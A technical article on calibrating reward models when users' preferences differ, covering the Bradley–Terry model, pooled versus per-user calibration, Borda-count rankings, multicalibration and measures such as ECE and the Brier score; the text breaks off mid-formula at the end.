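# Reward-model calibration when users' preferences differ

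## What a reward model's score means and when it is calibrated

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which estimates how much people will like the response. Chatbot developers use reward models because a language model produces too many responses in training for people to judge. Given two responses, a reward model also yields a probability that a person will prefer the first. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match people's choices, so that when it gives a probability of 70%, people prefer the first response about 70% of the time. Because people want different things from a chatbot, probabilities that match the choices of a whole population can still be wrong for a particular person in it.

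### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models are part of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, a language model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and then to imitate good answers that people have written. Developers then collect comparisons, because people often find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one. The survey's running example comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on the answers of several language models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The participant preferred the second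 answer. The prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response together make a preference pair. The pair does not show whether the participant cared about the name or the caveat, or how much.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a trained language model, remove the final layer that predicts words, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. No annotator ever supplies that number. Training has to infer it from choices, and for this it needs an assumption about how scores and choices are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

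P(a preferred to b) = σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, a and b are two responses to it, r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The difference r(x, a) − r(x, b) is the score gap. A gap of zero gives 50%, a positive gap gives more than that, and a negative gap less. Training then looks for the scores under which the recorded choices are most probable, by making this loss as small as possible:

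L = −(1/n) Σ log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

In the loss, a is the response the annotator chose, b is the one the annotator rejected, and n is the number of pairs. The sum runs over all pairs, and the logarithm is natural. A pair with equal scores adds 0.69 to the sum. A pair adds 0.05 if the chosen response scores 2.94 higher than the rejected one, and 2.99 if it scores 2.94 lower. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook for practitioners, also gives the size of the correction each pair causes during training. The correction is proportional to 1 − σ(gap), so a pair hardly changes the model once the model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one.

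It is less clear what event the probability describes. Bradley and Terry's formula suits players or teams that meet many times, whereas a response in a preference dataset is typically compared with only one other response, once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions under which the formula still holds. Each response has a fixed underlying value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the difference between an annotator's biases for two responses follows a logistic distribution. A prediction of 75% then means that a randomly drawn annotator will choose the first response with probability 75%. The paper notes that the same formula also follows if the randomness is in the act of choosing, in which case the same person would choose the first response three times out of four.

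Developers use a trained reward model in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses, and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, because the policy can otherwise learn to write responses that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one. Developers also filter training data by scoring a large pool of responses to many prompts and keeping, say, the top 30%.

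### Why only score gaps have a fixed meaning

Both formulas contain only the difference between two scores. Suppose a reward model gives three responses to the same prompt the scores 3.20, 2.10 and 0.26. The first leads the second by 1.10, which the logistic function converts to a 75% probability that the first is preferred. It leads the third by 2.94, which gives 95%. Subtracting 100 from all three scores makes them −96.80, −97.90 and −99.74 but leaves the gaps, the predictions and the loss unchanged. Subtracting a different constant for each prompt would not change the loss either. A score of 3.2 therefore has no meaning on its own, because a model trained on comparisons could equally well have given the same response −96.8. Some later methods fix the zero by holding the score of a reference point, called an anchor, at a set value.

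Raising e to the power of the score gap between two responses gives the odds that a person prefers the first one. A gap of 1.10 means odds of 3 to 1, and a gap of 2.94 means odds of 19 to 1.

In practice, the arbitrary part of the score may still carry some information. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took six open reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt, which preserves the order of responses within each prompt. They then selected the top 30% of a pool of responses to many prompts, using either the original or the adjusted scores, and compared people's ratings of the selected responses. For all six models, the average rating was lower with the adjusted scores, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4, and the drop was largest for a model trained on preference pairs. So the models' learned offsets partly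 tracked how good the responses to a prompt were. The Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee this, and the result does not justify reading a score of 3.2 as a grade.

### Ranking accuracy and calibration

Researchers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, which is the share of held-out preference pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Widely used benchmarks such as RewardBench work this way. Ranking accuracy depends only on the sign of each score gap, so a correct gap of 0.01 counts as much as a correct gap of 10.

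Calibration concerns the size of the gap between two responses' scores. A model is calibrated if, for every value of p, a share p of the comparisons to which it assigns probability p go the predicted way. It is overconfident if it predicts 90% and is right 60% of the time, and underconfident if those numbers are reversed. Most pairs have only one recorded choice, so nobody can check a single prediction of 70%. Checking calibration requires grouping many pairs with similar predictions and comparing their average prediction with the share of choices that went the predicted way. The expected calibration error summarizes these differences in one number, while the Brier score averages the squared distance between each prediction and its outcome.

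Calibration and ranking accuracy do not imply each other. If the two responses appear in random order, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help anyone choose between responses. Conversely, multiplying all of a calibrated reward model's scores by 10 breaks its calibration without changing its ranking accuracy. The same response in each pair still scores higher, but a gap of 1.10 becomes 11. The table shows the resulting predictions, along with those from dividing the scores by 10 instead.

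| Original score gap | Predicted preference | After multiplying scores by 10 | After dividing scores by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 62% | 99.3% | 51% |
| 1.10 | 75% | 99.998% | 53% |
| 2.94 | 95% | over 99.9999% | 57% |

People still split 3 to 1 on the pairs in the third row, but the model now predicts a split of about 60,000 to 1.

Training prevents this to some extent, because the Bradley–Terry loss is an instance of the logarithmic loss, which is lowest on average when the predicted probability is the true one. In Roitman's example of an event with a true probability of 70%, the expected loss is 0.611 for a prediction of 70%, 0.693 for 50%, and 0.764 for 90%. For the pairs that split 3 to 1, multiplying the scores by 10 would raise the average loss from 0.56 to about 2.75. A trained model can still be miscalibrated, however. The causes Roitman lists include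 noisy labels, a network that cannot represent the true probabilities, imperfect optimisation, and use on prompts unlike those in the training data.

A reward model doesn't need to be calibrated if only the order of responses matters. Sun and colleagues point out that picking out the good response only requires learning the true reward up to a monotonic transformation, meaning any change of scale that keeps the order. They therefore consider the Bradley–Terry loss optional and propose training an ordinary classifier instead. But using the probabilities requires the right scale as well. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) notes that widely spread scores push Bradley–Terry predictions towards 0 or 1. If scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one response gets more than a 90% chance of being preferred in about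 12% of randomly drawn pairs. With a standard deviation of 3, this happens in about 60% of pairs.

Some researchers use "calibration" in senses other than the one meant here. One is whether a chatbot's stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers marked "Confidence: 9" are right about nine times in ten. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the word this way in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They found that reward models tend to give higher scores to answers with high stated confidence, whether or not the answers are good, and they adjust the rewards to counter this. Other researchers speak of calibrating a reward model when they remove length bias from its scores. Longer responses tend to score higher, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says developers must correct for this explicitly, for example with a length penalty. Both problems can distort score gaps, but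 fixing either one does not ensure that predictions of 70% come true 70% of the time.

### How users' preferences differ

Preference heterogeneity means that the people making the choices want different things. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, describe real datasets as pools of anonymous annotators with very different tastes, values and expertise. The PRISM dataset alone has 1,500 participants from 75 countries. A natural model, used in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), gives each type of person its own reward function and assumes the Bradley–Terry formula holds separately for each type. Two users can then differ in which of two responses they prefer, or in how strongly they prefer it.

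Two users differ in order when they prefer opposite responses. Suppose two people ask how to get a coffee stain out of a shirt, and each sees a two-line answer and a long one that explains every step. One prefers the short answer and the other prefers the long one. The short answer might score 1.10 higher than the long one for the first person, who would choose it 75% of the time, and 1.10 lower for the second, who would choose it 25% of the time. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for how well assistants remember the way a user likes to be answered, predicts a similar split, with people high in "need for cognition", the enjoyment of effortful thinking, preferring detailed replies. The results of the earlier studies it draws on are less clear-cut. In one study of a music recommender, access to a chart with the reasons for each recommended song made users low in this trait more confident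 in the resulting playlist and users high in it less confident.

A difference in strength means both users prefer the same response, but with different firmness or consistency. Suppose both prefer the terse answer. One prefers it mildly and picks the terse answer to such questions three times out of four. The other prefers it firmly and picks it nineteen times out of twenty. Their score gaps are 1.10 and 2.94. Both gaps have the same sign, so a reward model can rank the pair correctly for both users, but its probability can be right for at most one.

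Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model differences in preference strength with a reward function that all annotators share. Each annotator's score gap is the shared gap times a personal multiplier. With a shared gap of 1.10, an annotator with a multiplier of 1 has a 75% chance of preferring the higher-scored response, and one with a multiplier of 2 has a 90% chance. This is the same operation as multiplying every score by 10, but applied to each person separately. A negative multiplier reverses a person's order on every pair, so the formula cannot represent two users who agree about some pairs and disagree about others.

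They interpret the multiplier as rationality or expertise, because a careful annotator picks the better answer more reliably than a careless one. But an annotator who cares more about the difference would make the same choices, because the formula contains only the product of the multiplier and the gap, so choices alone can't distinguish a weak preference from a careless annotator. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same arithmetic to simulate noisier annotators. If annotators label a pair correctly 90% of the time, halving every gap there lowers that to 75%.

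A single choice is even weaker evidence of how strong a preference is. In an example from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025), a person chooses apples over oranges and bananas over grapes, and nobody can tell from these choices which preference is stronger. Some datasets therefore record strength directly. For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators marked whether one response was "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. Such labels help rank one annotator's preferences by strength, but they are harder to compare between annotators, since one person's "much better" may be another's "slightly better".

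## Why a model calibrated for the population can be wrong for each user

A standard reward model receives no information about who is asking, so for any pair of responses it predicts the same preference probability for every user. When users differ, its best prediction for a pair is the average of their individual probabilities, which may be right for none of them.

### Users who differ in strength

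Suppose all of a chatbot's users lean towards response A over response B. Half are firm and choose A 95% of the time, while the other half are mild and choose it 55% of the time. Overall, A wins (0.95 + 0.55) / 2 = 75% of comparisons. A reward model trained on everyone's choices therefore learns to predict 75%, which corresponds to a score gap of 1.10.

The prediction has no pooled calibration error, because exactly 75% of the population's choices go to A. A randomly drawn annotator therefore has a 75% chance of choosing A, but no single user would choose A at that rate over repeated choices. The prediction is 20 points too low for firm users and 20 points too high for mild ones, and these errors cancel when the choices are pooled. The model predicts odds of 3 to 1 for everyone, whereas a firm user's odds are 19 to 1 and a mild user's are about 1.2 to 1.

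Ranking accuracy doesn't reveal the problem. The pooled model scores A above B, which agrees with 95% of the firm users' choices and 55% of the mild users' choices, or 75% overall. A model that had the true probability for each user would also score A above B every time, so its accuracy would be the same. The two models do differ in training loss, which is 0.56 per choice for the pooled model and 0.44 for the other, and in Brier score. But without information about the user, more training can't bring the pooled model's loss on this pair below 0.56, which it reaches by predicting 75%.

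The pooled score gap also understates the average strength of users' preferences. The gap is 2.94 for firm users and 0.20 for mild users, an average of 1.57, but the pooled gap is 1.10. The pooled gap is lower because training matches the average probability, and the logistic function compresses large gaps. Doubling a firm user's gap from 2.94 to 5.88 would raise the probability only from 95% to 99.7%, so the pooled prediction would hardly change.

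### Users who differ in order

Now suppose that 70% of users choose A 90% of the time, and the other 30% choose it 10% of the time. A wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of all comparisons, so the pooled model predicts 66% and is again perfectly calibrated for the population. But its prediction is 24 points too low for the majority and 56 points too high for the minority. It also ranks the pair wrongly for the minority, because it predicts that they prefer A when they usually reject it.

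| Group | Share of users | True chance of choosing A | Pooled prediction | Choices that agree with the pooled ranking | Choices that agree with the group's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 50% | 95% | 75% | 95% | 95% |
| Mild | 50% | 55% | 75% | 55% | 55% |
| Majority | 70% | 90% | 66% | 90% | 90% |
| Minority | 30% | 10% | 66% | 10% | 90% |

In this population, ranking accuracy does suffer. The pooled model predicts 66% of choices correctly, while a model that ranked B first for the minority would predict 90% correctly. But a developer would notice the loss only by comparing the two models, because 66% can also be the best possible accuracy. It would be if every user chose A 66% of the time.

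Users often differ both in which response they prefer and in how strongly they prefer it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which 90% of users slightly prefer one response, with a score gap of 0.5, and the other 10% find that response offensive, with a gap of 10.5 against it. Users in the majority choose it 62% of the time, and the offended users almost never do. The pooled probability of 56% looks like near-indifference, which is roughly right for the majority but badly wrong for the offended users.

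### Why even the pooled predictions can be wrong

A model that gives each response a single score can always fit the population's average on one pair, but it may be unable to fit the averages among three or more responses. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap between a and c is the gap between a and b plus the gap between b and c, so the odds multiply. If a beats b at 2 to 1 and b beats c at 2 to 1, then a must beat c at 4 to 1. The population's averages can break this rule even when every user's preferences follow it.

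Take three responses a, b and c. For half the users, a scores 2 higher than b, and b scores 2 higher than c. The other half are indifferent among all three.

| Pair | Users with preferences | Indifferent users | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| b against c | 88% | 50% | 69% |
| a against c | 98% | 50% | 74% |

A single set of scores predicts 69% for the first two pairs only if each pair has a gap of 0.80. These gaps add up to 1.60, so the model predicts 83% for a against c, when the true figure is 74%. Setting the gap between a and c to match 74% would make the other two predictions too low. If the training data contain each pair equally often, the loss is lowest when the first two gaps are 0.63. The model then predicts 65% for the first two pairs, which is underconfident, and 78% for a against c, which is overconfident.

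A larger network or more data would not remove this error. However strongly half the users prefer a, the indifferent half still choose it 50% of the time, so the population's probability of choosing a cannot exceed 75%. A Bradley–Terry probability, however, approaches 100% as the reward gap grows.

Shirali and colleagues prove that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry users do not follow any Bradley–Terry model. They use a test that applies to any three responses a, b and c. In a Bradley–Terry model, P(a beats b) × P(b beats c) × P(c beats a) always equals P(a beats c) × P(c beats b) × P(b beats a). In the example above, the two products are 0.12 and 0.07, so no Bradley–Terry model fits that mixture.

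When users rank responses in different orders, a reward model can be miscalibrated even for the population as a whole. Suppose a third of users rank three responses a, b, c, another third b, c, a, and the rest c, a, b, and everyone always chooses the response they rank higher. Two thirds of the population then prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. This is the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. No set of scores can put a above b, b above c, and c above a, so a model trained on equal numbers of each pair gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, which is 17 points from the population's actual preference.

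### What pooled training ranks by

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which order of responses pooled training produces. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. The annotator's identity is hidden context, and so are the criterion an annotator had in mind and a lapse of attention. They prove that Bradley–Terry training with hidden context ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response wins a comparison:

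BC(a) = (1/N) Σ P(a preferred to b)

Here N is the number of possible responses, the sum runs over every response b, and P is the share of the population's choices that go to a. A response's comparison with itself counts as one half. The name comes from a voting rule in which voters rank the candidates, and each candidate earns a point for every rival ranked below it on a ballot. The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each response any score, so the problems it reveals are not caused by a shortage of data or a weak network.

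A derivation by Shirali and colleagues, for a related method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs, shows why this happens. When the loss is at its minimum, a response's average predicted probability of winning equals the average share of comparisons it actually wins. A higher score always means a higher average prediction, so the scores rank responses in the same order as their actual average win rates. In the three-response example, a wins 69% of comparisons with b and 74% with c, and the trained model predicts 65% and 78%. Both pairs average about 72%, so the model matches the average even though each prediction is off by about 4 percentage points.

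Borda count can rank responses differently from average utility, which is the average of how much each user values a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of customers have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to them, while it is worth +10 to the other 20%, its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so students as a group gain from seeing it. But 80% of choices go against it, so the pooled model gives it the lower score, even though the model's prediction that 20% of customers want the information is perfectly calibrated.

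Except for some unusual distributions, the two rankings agree if users' deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. Ordinary noise in people's judgements therefore need not change the order. The Pell Grant example breaks this condition because customers disagree about the grant much more than about other content. In a simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues, options ranged from 0 to 1. An option below 0.8 had a utility equal to its position, while an option above 0.8 had a utility of either twice its position or zero, depending on a hidden coin flip. An option at 0.9 had an average utility of 0.9 but a Borda count of only about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for an option at 0.7. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count.

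They also found an effect of hidden context in real data. In one dataset, annotators had judged some pairs of responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. A pooled model is trained on all the pairs without receiving the criterion used for each. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the pooled model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1% of cases, compared with 3.7% for a reward model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons. The pooled model's accuracy on helpfulness was 68.2%, compared with 72.6% for a model trained only on the helpfulness comparisons.

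The Borda ranking also depends on which responses developers put into the comparisons. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, there are two equally common types of user and three responses:

| Response | Reward for type 1 | Reward for type 2 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second response has the highest average reward and narrowly beats the first in direct comparisons. If the third response makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, pooled training also gives the second response the highest score. At 4%, the first response scores highest instead, even though users' preferences haven't changed. Collecting more data at the same proportions would not reverse this result.

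Shirali and colleagues tested how often this could matter, using 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They treated groups with different political leanings as the user types and estimated each group's reward for each answer. For 306 questions (20%), the Borda ranking could change with the mix of answers sampled for comparison, and for 136 the top answer could change. In most cases, though, the Borda ranking agreed with the ranking by average reward, possibly because the groups often answered alike. The researchers also trained a reward model on pooled choices from three simulated types of user, one preferring long texts, one short and one medium-length. The model agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs.

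If users differ only in how strongly they prefer one response to another, an ideal pooled model ranks every pair correctly for everyone. A user who prefers a to b is also more likely to choose a over any third response than to choose b over it, so if all users prefer a to b, a has the higher Borda count. If users disagree about which of two responses is better, any shared ranking is wrong for some of them. The pooled ranking can even contradict most of the direct choices between the two responses. In the table above, the second response wins about 50.2% of its comparisons with the first, but pooled training can still rank the first higher.

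### What anonymous choices cannot reveal

A better training method can't recover the average reward from the same data. Shirali and colleagues prove in their Proposition 5.1 that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from choices that carry no information about who made them. This holds whenever there are at least two responses and two types of user, and choice probabilities change continuously with the score gap. Learning here only means beating chance by some fixed margin with a limited number of comparisons, whatever the users' rewards are.

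One proof starts with any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by 100, and adds indifferent users until the original ones make up 1% of the total. The average reward of each response stays the same, but 99% of users now choose by coin flip. Repeating these steps brings the data as close to pure coin flips as one likes, whatever the ranking by average reward. A method that worked for every population would therefore have to find different rankings in practically identical data.

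Two populations can also choose A over B at the same overall rate even though the average score gap favours A in one and B in the other. In the first, every user chooses A 60.02% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 in favour of A. In the second, 80% of users choose A 75% of the time, and the other 20% choose it 0.1% of the time. A still wins 60.02% of comparisons, but the average score gap is 0.50 in favour of B.

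Calibration has the same problem. Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous choices don't allow a consistent estimate of how much users' score gaps vary. Their proof covers methods that minimize a sum of losses over data points, as most machine learning methods do. When each randomly drawn person makes one choice, this sum depends on the population only through the pooled probability. Anonymous data therefore can't distinguish the population of firm and mild users from one in which everyone chooses A 75% of the time.

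We can measure how much users differ on a pair of responses if we know which choices came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is. Suppose each user in the firm-and-mild population chose between A and B twice. Firm users would choose A both times in 90.25% of cases and mild users in 30.25%, which averages to 60.25%. If everyone had a 75% chance of choosing A, the figure would be 56.25%. The difference, 0.04, is the variance of the users' probabilities, and its square root, 0.20, is the pooled model's error for each user. Shirali and colleagues train a second model to predict such joint choices from people's answers to different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. Identifying which users are firm still requires information about each user.

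### From pooled to per-user calibration

Algorithmic fairness researchers have studied the same problem in predictions about people, such as whether someone will repay a loan. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a population of two equally large groups, where an event is certain to happen to everyone in one group and to nobody in the other. A model that predicts 50% for everyone is calibrated for the population but off by 50 percentage points for each person. This error is avoidable if the available data show who belongs to which group.

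Their remedy is a stricter standard called multicalibration. It starts from a collection of groups, which may overlap, and requires the model to be calibrated within every one of them. Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, write the condition as follows, for every group c and every predicted value v:

E[ c(x) · (y − v) | f(x) = v ] ≈ 0

Here x is a case, f(x) is the predicted probability, and y is the outcome, coded 0 or 1. The function c(x) equals 1 if the case belongs to the group and 0 otherwise. In words, among group members who receive the prediction v, the outcome happens with a frequency of about v. For a tolerance α, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require that in each group, after leaving out at most a share α of the members, the average true probability among those with prediction v is within α of v. They also give a procedure that corrects a model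 until it meets this standard.

For a reward model, a case is one user's comparison of two responses, and y records whether the user chose the first. If the only group is the whole population, the condition is pooled calibration. Adding groups such as older users, or people who have preferred short answers before, gives calibration by group. Treating each user's choices as a separate group gives per-user calibration. A model that is exactly calibrated for every user is also calibrated for the population, but the reverse doesn't hold. The model that predicts 75% for both firm and mild users fails the condition once either group is in the collection. Fixing it requires giving it information about the user, because without that it must make the same prediction for both groups.

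A pooled check is especially likely to miss miscalibration in small groups. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), an overview of calibration research, gives the example of a medical predictor that is calibrated for patients in general but not for the few with a certain medical history. If predictions are off by 30 points for a group that makes up 2% of the data, that group adds at most 0.6 points to the overall error.

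A weaker standard, multiaccuracy, only requires the average prediction in each group to match the average outcome. A model could meet it while predicting 95% where a user's true probability is 55%, and 55% where it is 95%. Gopalan and colleagues define a series of standards between multiaccuracy and multicalibration. The first standard above multiaccuracy ensures that predictions within a group vary no more than the true probabilities do, apart from a small tolerance. This rules out one form of overconfidence, in which a model makes sharp distinctions among people who are alike.

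Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out that predicting accurately in every conceivable subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample can't provide. Per-user calibration is a weaker requirement because it still averages over one person's choices. If a user's preference is firm on practical questions and mild on history, a model could predict 75% for both and remain calibrated for that user.

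Even so, calibrating for each user is demanding because each one supplies so little data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of examples their procedure needs. The bound grows slowly with the number of groups, but in proportion to (1/γ)^1.5, where γ is the smallest group's share of the population. Going from two equal groups to 1,500, one for each participant in the PRISM dataset, multiplies that factor by about 20,000, though a practical method may need far fewer examples than the bound. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the choice between pooled and separate models as a trade-off between bias and variance. A single pooled model is biased for users who differ from the average, while a separate model for each user has too little data to be reliable. The paper analyses two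 compromises. One gives each cluster of similar users its own reward model, and the other gives each user a few personal parameters on top of features learned from everyone.

### Is a calibrated average enough?

One might object that a shared model only needs to be calibrated on average. If a model has no information about a user, 75% is the best available prediction, and any other number would do worse on average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend a similar position with a hypothetical weather forecast. A year ahead, an algorithm gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the first city complains that its sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's but were given a much higher chance of rain. The complaint fails because nobody could have told the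 sunny days from the rainy ones in advance.

Shirali and colleagues also mention that one model for everyone may be preferable when users' types are unknown while the system is in use, or when a broadly accepted notion of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences.

The objection is right about a model that has no information about individual users, and for such a model the 75% is not a training error. But a chatbot can often tell its users apart by their earlier choices, their instructions and the changes they request to answers. Once a system has such information, 75% may no longer be the best available prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues similarly expect calibration only for groups that an algorithm could efficiently identify from the available data.

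The objection also assumes that pooled training produces a calibrated average, which may not be true with three or more responses. It also isn't obvious which average a shared model should aim for. Shirali and colleagues argue for the average reward. Choices determine each user's rewards only up to an added constant, and their paper shows that, under mild conditions, only a weighted sum of users' rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those constants. This rules out, for example, maximizing the reward of the worst-off type of user. But we can't tell a weak preference from carelessness by looking at choices alone, so averaging inferred rewards gives careless annotators less influence. It also gives people with extreme preferences more influence, which Siththaranjan and colleagues note would help the low-income students in their example but could be quite dangerous elsewhere.

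Mathematics alone can't settle how to aggregate users' preferences, which Shirali and colleagues call a social and policy question. In their survey, Liu and colleagues see the central statistical challenge as deciding whether to estimate an average utility, a subgroup's or one person's, rather than merely fitting a richer model. A developer who has to pick one default answer for everyone may reasonably use the pooled 75%. But a system that treats it as the probability that the current user prefers A will be overconfident about every mild user and underconfident about every firm one.

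## How calibration is measured, for everyone and for one user

Measuring calibration requires averaging over many choices, and the result depends on which choices are averaged together. The average over all users is easy to estimate, but it hid the errors for the firm and mild users. An average over one person's choices would reveal such errors, but most datasets contain too few choices per person to estimate it well.

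### Expected calibration error

The most common measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, for example ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1. In each bin, the evaluator compares the average predicted probability with the share of comparisons that went the predicted way. The ECE is the average of the absolute differences, weighted by the number of comparisons in each bin:

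ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · | observed_m − predicted_m |

Here n_m is the number of comparisons in bin m, and n is the total. Suppose a reward model makes predictions for 100 pairs, and the evaluator records the probability the model gives to the higher-scoring response in each pair.

| Bin | Comparisons | Average prediction | Times people chose the higher-scored response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
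| 50–60% | 40 | 55% | 22 (55%) | 0 points |
| 70–80% | 40 | 75% | 26 (65%) | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 20 | 95% | 16 (80%) | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07. A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with the average prediction on the horizontal axis and the observed share on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Two of the three points here lie below it, so the model is overconfident when it makes firm predictions.

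ECE depends on the choice of bins. If a model predicts 72% for some pairs and 78% for equally many others, and the true figures are 62% and 88%, a single bin from 70% to 80% shows no error. Narrower bins would separate the two sets of pairs, but each bin would then hold fewer choices and its observed share would be noisier. In *Measuring multi-calibration*, Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) avoid ECE because of this trade-off and use the Kuiper statistic, which needs no bins. To compute it, one sorts the comparisons by predicted probability, keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction, and divides the distance between the total's highest and lowest values by the number of comparisons. In the table, people chose the higher-scored response 64 times and the model predicted 71, so the statistic is at least 0.07. Papers on reward models nevertheless mostly report ECE.

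### Why the order of the two responses matters

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. If an evaluator measures calibration using the model's probability that the first response wins, that response always wins, so its observed win rate is 100% in every bin. Measured this way, the model in the table has an ECE of 0.41, while a perfectly calibrated model with the same spread of predictions would have an ECE of 0.37. Only a model that gave every chosen response a probability of 100% would have an ECE of zero.

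*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) describes this problem and two ways to avoid it. Pikus and colleagues had earlier used the larger of the two probabilities in each pair, as in the table above, which restricts predictions to the range from 50% to 100%. Shen and colleagues instead enter each pair twice, once in each order, with outcome 1 when the chosen response comes first and 0 when it comes second. A prediction of 75% for the chosen response therefore also appears as 25% for the rejected one. Both methods give the same ECE, but entering pairs twice covers the whole range from 0% to 100%.

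*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, also symmetrises the pairs this way. The reliability diagram then looks the same when rotated 180° about its centre. An overconfident model produces a line flatter than the diagonal, and an underconfident one an S-shaped curve.

The mirrored copies added by symmetrising contain no new evidence, so 100 pairs still count as 100 observations when estimating the noise. With an odd number of bins, the middle bin contains both copies of every pair in it, so its average prediction and observed share are always exactly 50%. With five bins, for example, the bin from 40% to 60% contributes no error however poor the predictions are. An even number of bins avoids this.

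Predicting 50% for every pair gives an ECE of zero on symmetrised data, so a model can lower its ECE just by moving its predictions towards 50%. Shen and colleagues trained reward models on the UltraFeedback preference dataset and tested their calibration on pairs from RewardBench. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 30% of the training pairs reduced the ECE from 0.183 to 0.086, because the noise pushed predictions towards 50%. With the same amount of noise, the model kept about 94% of its original ranking accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The lower ECE doesn't justify adding label noise, so readers need to consider ECE together with a measure of how informative the predictions are.

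### Log loss and the Brier score

The log loss and the Brier score compare each prediction with its own outcome, so neither requires bins. Let p be the predicted probability that the first response wins, and let y be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise:

Log loss = −(1/n) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

Lower is better for both the log loss and the Brier score. The log loss is the Bradley–Terry training loss, computed on held-out pairs. Reversing the order of a pair changes p to 1 − p and y to 1 − y, which leaves both measures unchanged, so the ordering trap does not affect them. They differ most on confident mistakes. If a model gives a 99.9% probability to a response that people reject, the pair adds 6.9 to the log loss sum but just under 1 to the Brier score sum, so a few such pairs can dominate the log loss.

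When the true probability is t and the model predicts q, the expected Brier score is t(1 − t) + (q − t)². The first term comes from the randomness of the choice, and no model can remove it. The second term is the squared error of the prediction. For the users who choose a response 95% and 55% of the time, a model that predicts each user's true probability scores 0.0475 and 0.2475, or 0.1475 on average. Predicting the pooled 75% for both users adds 0.20² = 0.04, the variance of their probabilities, and raises the average to 0.1875.

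A Brier score is hard to judge on its own because it also depends on how predictable the choices are. The correct prediction for the mild user, whose choices are harder to predict, scores 0.2475. The pooled prediction scores a better 0.0875 on the firm user's choices, even though it is 20 points too low for that user. Brier scores are therefore useful for comparing models on the same choices, but much less useful for comparing users or datasets.

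On symmetrised pairs, the Brier score also separates calibration from informativeness:

Brier score = 0.25 + calibration term − resolution

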